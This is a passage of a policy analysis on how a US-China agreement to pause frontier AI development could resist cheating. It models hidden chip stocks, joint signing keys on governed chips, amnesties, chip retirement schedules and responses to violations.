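A government might also cheat because it thinks its rival already has. Aarne and Petrie describe their game as a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the other cooperates too. Their payoffs let us calculate how much suspicion a deal can survive.

If the first cheater in the same example would have a 70% chance of winning, cheating against an honest rival is worth 0.945 (1.35 × 0.7), slightly less than the 1 that comes from keeping the deal. But if the rival is already cheating, keeping the deal is worth only 0.405 (1.35 × 0.3), while cheating as well would make the race even and be worth 0.675 (1.35 × 0.5). A government therefore does better to cheat if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival is cheating.

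If faster detection cut the first cheater's odds from 70% to 60%, the deal could hold even if each side saw up to a 58% chance that the other was cheating. Good inspection therefore helps even when nobody is cheating, because each side would lose less by wrongly trusting the other.

For the US and Chinese governments, 17 per cent is a low level of mutual suspicion. JD Vance, the US vice president, has questioned whether China would also pause if the United States did, as Ammann discusses in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. An incomplete Chinese declaration could add to that doubt even if Beijing had honestly tried to find every smuggled chip and failed.

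### Whether the other side would retaliate

Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected cheating ends the deal. Gan examines whether the honest side would want to end it. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative values, keeping the deal is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6.

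A side that keeps the deal gets a certain payoff of 2.5, while one that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time removes the expected gain from cheating, since (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32. Fairly weak inspection can therefore deter cheating. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a country worried about a reckless rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

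In this example, the threat of retaliation is believable because the country that had been ahead would rather race openly than wait. It stops being believable when Gan uses the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. That country would then rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter its rival. The threat would work only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made racing safe enough.

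This suggests that a higher P(doom) does not always make a deal more stable, because the danger that discourages one side from cheating also discourages the other from responding. A cheater that expected its rival to back down would not expect a race, so the danger of one would deter it less.

Small violations raise the same difficulty. A government could stop short of a secret training run but refuse one inspection, or quietly study how to defeat the chips' security. The other side might not think any of these steps worth starting a dangerous race over. Aarne and Petrie leave small violations out of their model, although they accept that a real deal's survival may depend on how governments handle them. They also think a deal could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections. But finding one secret data centre would make the other side wonder how many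 more there were.

### Why joint keys can slow retaliation

Joint keys would keep the honest side's governed chips bound by the old rules while the cheater broke them. In the illustration above, a country that hid 10% of its chips for 12 months would have a 66% chance of winning against a rival that could respond at once. If the rival instead needed six more months to free its governed chips, and only the hidden chips ran in the meantime, the cheater's chance would rise to 74%, right at Aarne and Petrie's threshold. If the cheater could also unlock its own governed chips, and used all its chips during those six months, its chance would be 91%.

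Gan's model is similarly sensitive to how soon the honest side can restart. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later needs less time to catch up. Deterring it then requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the deal is worth. If the honest side can restart immediately, that point comes after 18.9 months. A one-month delay brings it forward to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay to 10.9. By the same calculation, a delay of more than about five months would rule out the deal from the start. Unlocking millions of chips without the other government's signature could easily take that long.

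Aarne and Petrie's worst case is a software flaw that lets one government free a very large number of its chips at once. That government could then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rival bound by them. They think even the possibility of this might make joint rules unacceptable to major states. Overall, they expect deals based on verification to be more stable, if such deals can address the original risks.

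Binding rules do have an important advantage, because working keys would prevent the sudden rush by both sides that could follow if a verification deal collapsed. A country that left by making chips without the protections would need time to build up a stock, and its rival might notice. Binding rules would also be better if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, because retaliation would come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not consider such a fast advantage plausible at present.

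However, this argument for binding rules assumes that nearly all chips are governed, since the owners of ungoverned chips could rush ahead anyway.

### Cheating with the keys themselves

A government could also abuse its half of the signing arrangement, most simply by refusing to sign. Because the firmware expires, either government can threaten to let every governed chip lock. The threat is strongest from the side with more ungoverned chips, since it would lose less computing power if the governed chips locked. The threat would be stronger still from a government that had secretly freed its own chips.

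Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the life of the existing firmware, so that the old rules stay in force if negotiations fail. Their design allows for many signatories, a majority of whom could approve the extension. With only two signatories, a majority means both, so the extension would have to require either one signature or two.

If one signature is enough, a government can publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension for the old firmware and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

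Inspectors could have each chip produce a signed report of the firmware it is running. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that would number every signature in order and never produce two that conflict. They leave the details to future research. The device would help only if the government had no copy of the key elsewhere.

A government could avoid the firmware reports by claiming that the chips were lost. If extensions needed both signatures, a "lost" chip would lock within three months unless its holder could defeat the hardware. If one signature were enough, the government could keep the chip running indefinitely. Accepting one signature, as a remedy for a refusal to sign, would therefore make it easier to hide governed chips.

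Letting the licences of missing chips lapse would solve this. But if each licence needs both governments' signatures, either could also refuse to renew the licences of chips that were not missing.

False reports of loss are also easier to believe when real losses are common. Suppose a country has 5 million governed chips and loses one in a thousand in an ordinary year. A claim of 5,000 losses would look normal, but a claim of 100,000 would not. Sealed shipments and supervised destruction of broken chips would lower the normal loss rate, so a country could hide fewer chips behind false reports.

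Another remedy is a set of baseline rules that would take effect when firmware expired. Chips could still run small jobs and approved models but could not develop new models. A refusal to sign would then stop frontier research without shutting down hospitals or banks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. They also mention accepting the veto, on the grounds that dangerous AI development should require every major power's consent. A country that is behind in AI can accept this more easily than one that is ahead.

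### What Washington and Beijing would each fear

The model treats the two countries as equals, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US computing power at about ten times China's. American companies can also order chips from the allied factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. The United States may therefore be most tempted to stay out of a deal or leave it openly.

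In Aarne and Petrie's example, a country with an 80% chance of winning would not join the deal, because 1.35 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly more than the deal is worth, although they suggest that such a country might still join. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the weaker side's concessions made the deal at least 8% more valuable to it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that such a bargain exists. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, he argues, and these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. He argues that a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. From the American side, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China is behind in AI models and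 hardware, and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

China would start a race with a lower chance of winning, perhaps 20% if the American chance is 80%, so a modest hidden stock might not make cheating worthwhile. But a deal that kept China in second place would also be worth less to it. If Beijing valued victory at three times such a deal, cheating would be worthwhile with only a 37% chance of winning. Gan's model shows the same pattern: when the stronger country can expect 60% of the control resulting from an open race instead of half, cooperation lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the weaker country gains less from cooperating.

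Washington would mainly fear smuggled or secretly made chips, which it could not count. China is the largest market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, so its capacity to make undeclared chips could grow. Beijing would have more to fear from the United States openly leaving the deal.

### Insurance or preparation for attack

Each government would have defensive reasons to keep some chips outside joint key control. Those chips would protect it if the other government refused to sign with its key, if someone found a flaw in the governed hardware, or if it had to respond quickly to cheating.

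China has particular reason to want insurance, because US export policy has changed direction several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule permitting sales of some advanced chips to China, which McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* called incoherent and unenforceable. According to CNAS (2026), sales under the rule could have reached the equivalent of almost 900,000 Nvidia H200s, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. By November Washington was tightening its limits again. AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from such reversals that they could lose access to American chips at any time. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes how the same uncertainty pushed Chinese companies to develop alternatives. China is therefore unlikely to depend willingly on an American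 signature for its chips.

The US case for insurance depends more on doubts about inspection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that even the conditions on legal H200 sales were difficult to audit and enforce. If American officials expected some Chinese chips to stay hidden, they would want enough unrestricted chips of their own to respond.

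The effect of such a reserve depends on whether both sides have one. In the illustration with six months of unlocking, the cheater has a 74% chance of winning when neither side has a declared reserve. If each openly keeps another 10% of its chips ungoverned, the cheater's chance falls to 69%, because the honest side can start work at once. If only the cheater has such a reserve, its chance rises to 77%.

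A hidden reserve of chips does not reassure the rival, even if its owner intends it purely for defence. The rival cannot see that intention, and the same chips could start a prohibited training run the next day. A government might still prefer to hide its reserve, for fear that declaring it would invite sabotage or demands to give it up. If inspectors later found the chips, they could not rely on the government's explanation, because a government planning to cheat would give the same one.

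## Terms that would reduce the risk

Joint keys should be among the last parts of a deal to take effect. If they locked new chips while large stocks remained outside joint control, they would slow the honest side's response and barely hinder a cheater. Negotiators would first have to stop those stocks from growing, find as much of them as they could, and retire most of what they found.

| Stage | Term | Breakout it narrows | Main cost | Likely opponents |
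|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signature | Governance features on new chips | Both | Redesign and delay | Chip makers, wary foreign buyers |
| Before signature | Preserved sales records | Covert | Very little | Suppliers guarding customer lists |
| At entry | Simultaneous declarations | Covert | Exposes sensitive sites | Both militaries |
| At entry | Amnesty for smuggled chips | Covert | Rewards past smuggling | US prosecutors, Congress |
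| At entry | Staged consolidation | Both | Moving costs and downtime | Small owners |
| During the deal | Caps on clusters and production | Both | Lost growth | Chip makers, cloud companies |
| During the deal | Trade-in and retirement | Overt | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars | Owners, finance ministries |
| During the deal | Late activation of joint enforcement | Neither, but keeps the honest side quick to respond | Weaker limits at first | Anyone who wants binding limits soon |
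| During the deal | Declared reserves | Widens overt, but insures against a withheld signature | More chips ready for a race | Whichever side fears a walkout more |
| After a violation | Graded responses and fast release | Both, by deterrence | False alarms may escalate | Whichever side expects accusations |

### Before signature

Starting joint key control sooner would leave fewer chips outside it. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100e in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, each month of delay adds about 1.9 million ungoverned H100e, more than the whole stock in Chinese hands at the end of 2025.

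Either government could start reducing the risk before a treaty is signed. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research points out that regulators can require manufacturers to build location checks into new chips. Current chips are poorly protected against tampering, so an early rule would also have to require better protection. New chips could also include blank, write-once memory where inspectors could add both governments' keys if a deal were reached. Chinese buyers would probably suspect a backdoor until their own engineers had examined the design.

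Preserving sales records is much cheaper. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and that foreign inspectors check samples. Either government could already order its companies to keep those records. The deal should also count chips bought since a date before the talks became public. Otherwise, companies could stockpile chips during the negotiations and declare only those they bought afterwards.

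### Declarations and amnesty

If one government declared its chips first, the other could adjust its own figures. To prevent this, each could first hand over a hash of its complete chip register, which would expose any later change, and both could then reveal the registers on the same day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to submit a register with locations and serial numbers. Countries would then update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

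An amnesty would ease Chinese companies' fear of exposing their suppliers. By December 2025, according to Gomes, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, that is 7,000 to 9,000 H100e, or little more than 1% of Epoch's estimate for all smuggled chips. Washington would gain far more from an amnesty that brought in even a fifth of the remaining smuggled chips than it did from this case.

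The amnesty could cover chips that owners acquired before the baseline date, and bar inspectors from passing serial numbers to prosecutors. It would need a firm deadline, after which any undeclared chip would count as a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest also offering payments or cheap electricity to owners who come forward, and buying broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for a hidden site. Buying all 660,000 H100e would cost roughly $12–15 billion. Many in Congress would object to paying for chips that reached China illegally.

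### Staged consolidation

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to move into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. A cluster of that size would also need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the draft allows for a training run.

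Other proposals set higher thresholds. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start licensing clusters at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would find clusters of this size more easily, but each unmonitored site could have much more computing power.

Inspectors can find large sites faster than small ones, so Scher and colleagues also discuss staged deadlines. In their example, data centres above 100,000 H100e would have to comply within 10 days, and those above 10,000 within the next 30. They concede that staging would give governments more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The example also fits badly with their training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 100,000 H100e could complete a run of that size in under three hours. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fit better, because the same cluster would need 12 days to reach it, longer than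 the 10-day deadline.

An appendix to the draft has a more careful schedule:

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of the size it covers could first finish a prohibited run, except for the very largest clusters. But the two-year deadline conflicts with the 120 days in the draft's main text.

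Negotiators could answer much of the objection to staging by requiring every owner to declare its chips and stop moving them on the same day. Inspections and transfers would then follow in stages, and owners could not gain time by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Scher and colleagues also propose sending inspectors to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. These steps would not reveal chips that were already hidden, but they would make it harder to hide more.

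### Caps, trade-ins and retirement

Governments would need to revise the limit on unmonitored clusters as algorithms improved. Aarne and Petrie would tighten it if oversight worked badly or small clusters became more dangerous, and relax it if oversight worked well. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which Washington and Beijing would both have to agree.

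In Gan's model, growth in computing capacity makes a long pause harder to sustain. A cap on chip production would slow that growth. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's governing council limit output to replacements and modest expansion, but only one of the other seven proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes production caps, which chip makers would strongly oppose.

It would be easier to win support for trade-ins. Owners would hand in old chips for destruction and get a discount on governed ones, so chip manufacturers would gain business. The discount should depend on the old chips' computing power, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), because a chip-for-chip exchange would tempt Chinese owners to surrender weak H20s and keep their H100s. Washington would also have to let Chinese companies buy governed chips at least as good as those they gave up, which supporters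 of export controls would oppose. Large-scale trade-ins could not begin until governed chips existed.

A retirement schedule would shrink the existing stock faster than waiting for chips to fail. To remove 90% of its stock in five years, each side would have to retire 37% of its remaining chips every year, about ten times the rate at which chips failed in the Titan supercomputer. Each side could retire its chips in small steps, waiting before each new step for inspectors to confirm that the other side had completed the last one.

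Retiring chips would also leave fewer to monitor, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring largely determines how long a deal can last. Halving that cost extends cooperation from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

### Equal ceilings or equal percentages

Because the two stocks are so unequal, the formula for the cut matters as much as its size. If each side retired 90% of its declared ungoverned chips, the 15.7 million H100e that Epoch AI traced to US companies would fall to 1.57 million, and China's official 1.12 million would fall to 112,000. The United States would still have 14 times as many H100e as China, although its companies would have retired 14 times as many.

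A ceiling of 200,000 ungoverned H100e for each country would remove America's lead. American companies would have to retire or replace 98.7% of their chips, compared with 82% for Chinese companies. If China also left 660,000 smuggled H100e off its declaration, it would have 860,000 ungoverned H100e to America's 200,000. The United States would therefore prefer percentage cuts, at least until it trusted China's count, and China would prefer a ceiling.

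Past arms control treaties have used both approaches. The 1991 START treaty set the same ceiling of 6,000 deployed warheads for the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had similar arsenals. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits on battleships, at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The three countries scrapped dozens of ships under the treaty, but Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

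A compromise would begin with percentage cuts in ungoverned chips and move towards an equal ceiling on them as inspections reduced the uncertainty about smuggled chips. America could keep its overall lead by holding more governed chips. Washington might accept this if it could quickly free those chips from joint control after a violation.

### When to switch on joint enforcement

At first, governed chips could only report how their owners used them. Once ungoverned capacity had fallen below an agreed share, a firmware update could make the chips enforce the rules as well. Until then, either government could respond to cheating without first having to unlock its own chips.

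Training time would be a better trigger for enforcement than a share of the world's chips, because 5% of 40 million H100e is still 2 million. For example, enforcement might begin when neither side's ungoverned chips could finish a leading 2026 training run, roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in under six months. That would allow each side about 190,000 ungoverned H100e.

A government that hid chips would appear to meet this trigger's condition sooner, so the calculation should include an allowance for undeclared stock. If negotiators used the top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips, 1.6 million H100e, the condition could not be met until an amnesty or search had narrowed the range.

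### Declared reserves

An equal, declared reserve of ungoverned chips would protect each side if the other withheld its signature, but a government that left the deal could use those chips immediately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left idle under an agreement could lead to very fast AI progress after it ended. Whether a reserve is acceptable depends on what the deal forbids. A reserve of 100,000 H100e might be acceptable in a deal meant to stop either side from racing ahead, but within 12 days a government could use it to break a strict ban on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

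Chips that can run models but cannot train them would make a safer reserve. MIRI recommends developing such chips, but cautions that a determined state might be able to train on the specialised chips now on sale. Even chips that could not train models could run AI systems that do research for a hidden project, so inspectors would still have to monitor the reserve.

### Responding to violations

Under the draft treaty, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The governing council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus, so either could block any action against itself.

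The draft also lets a country act alone if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence, first by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or bombing data centres. The council would review the action afterwards. Few people would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over one refused inspection. Smaller penalties, fixed in advance, would be more believable.

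One such penalty would make a government forfeit *k* declared chips for every hidden chip that inspectors found, in addition to the hidden chip itself. If inspectors find a hidden chip with probability *q*, hiding it reduces the government's expected stock when

*k* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the chance of discovery were 30%, the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 declared chips for each hidden one to deter hiding chips. That figure holds only if all chips are equally valuable, and a government planning a secret project might value the hidden ones more.

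If one side cheated seriously, the honest side's governed chips should be released from joint control. But if a government could release its own chips alone, a cheater could do so in secret, and if release needed both governments' signatures, the cheater could refuse to sign. One possible solution is to let either government order a release, but only in public and for both countries' chips at once. A chip would accept the order only if, say, three of five neutral countries had signed a statement that they had published the order. Those countries would only confirm publication and would not have to decide who had cheated.

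A cheater would gain no head start from such an order, because its rival's chips would unlock at the same moment. But either government could end the binding rules at any time, which gives up much of the protection against a sudden race. The witnesses would also have to act within days, since a slow restart weakens deterrence. Three witnesses colluding with one government could approve a secret release.

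Withdrawal terms have similar limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. A member could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country that was catching up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the departing country would surrender or disable its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that left because it felt threatened would be unlikely to do that. Joint keys could at least keep its governed chips under the deal's limits until the notice period ended.

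Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters. That would deter either country from quitting the deal, but in a crisis each government might want to use this power first.

### A worked example

Suppose China enters a deal with the stock it had at the end of 2025: 1.12 million declared H100e and 660,000 smuggled ones that it does not declare. The prohibited act is a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with each H100e doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. If an amnesty and searches find a share *a* of the hidden chips, and China then retires a share *r* of everything declared, the residual stock of hidden chips is

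660,000 × (1 − *a*),

and the declared ungoverned stock is

(1,120,000 + 660,000 × *a*) × (1 − *r*).

A secret run uses only the hidden chips, while an open run uses both groups. Suppose also that inspectors need six months to discover a secret run. The other government's warning is how much time is left in the run when that government learns of it. The last column shows the shorter of the two warnings.

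| Terms in force | Hidden (H100e) | Declared, ungoverned (H100e) | Secret run | Open run | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | 660,000 | 1.12 million | 53 days | 20 days | None |
| Retire 90% of declared chips | 660,000 | 112,000 | 53 days | 45 days | None |
| Find 80% of hidden chips | 132,000 | 1.65 million | 263 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Both | 132,000 | 165,000 | 263 days | 117 days | 81 days |
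| Both, plus a reserve of 100,000 | 132,000 | 265,000 | 263 days | 88 days | 81 days |
| Both, but 5% of Huawei's output goes missing for two years | 220,000 | 165,000 | 158 days | 90 days | None |

Finding the hidden chips would reduce the risk most. If they stayed hidden, the other government would have no warning of a secret run, even if every declared chip were retired. Once inspectors have found most of the hidden chips, retiring declared chips helps by extending the open run from 20 days to 117. The reserve does no harm here, because a secret run would still give less warning than an open one. Even at Huawei's expected 2026 output, a modest leak of chips from the factories would cancel the gains from both finding hidden chips and retiring declared ones.

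The 80%, the 90% and the six months are invented, and a real cheater would probably train more slowly than this. The deal's limit on training matters even more than these assumptions. If the deal banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the 132,000 chips that the search missed could finish one in nine days, and inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.
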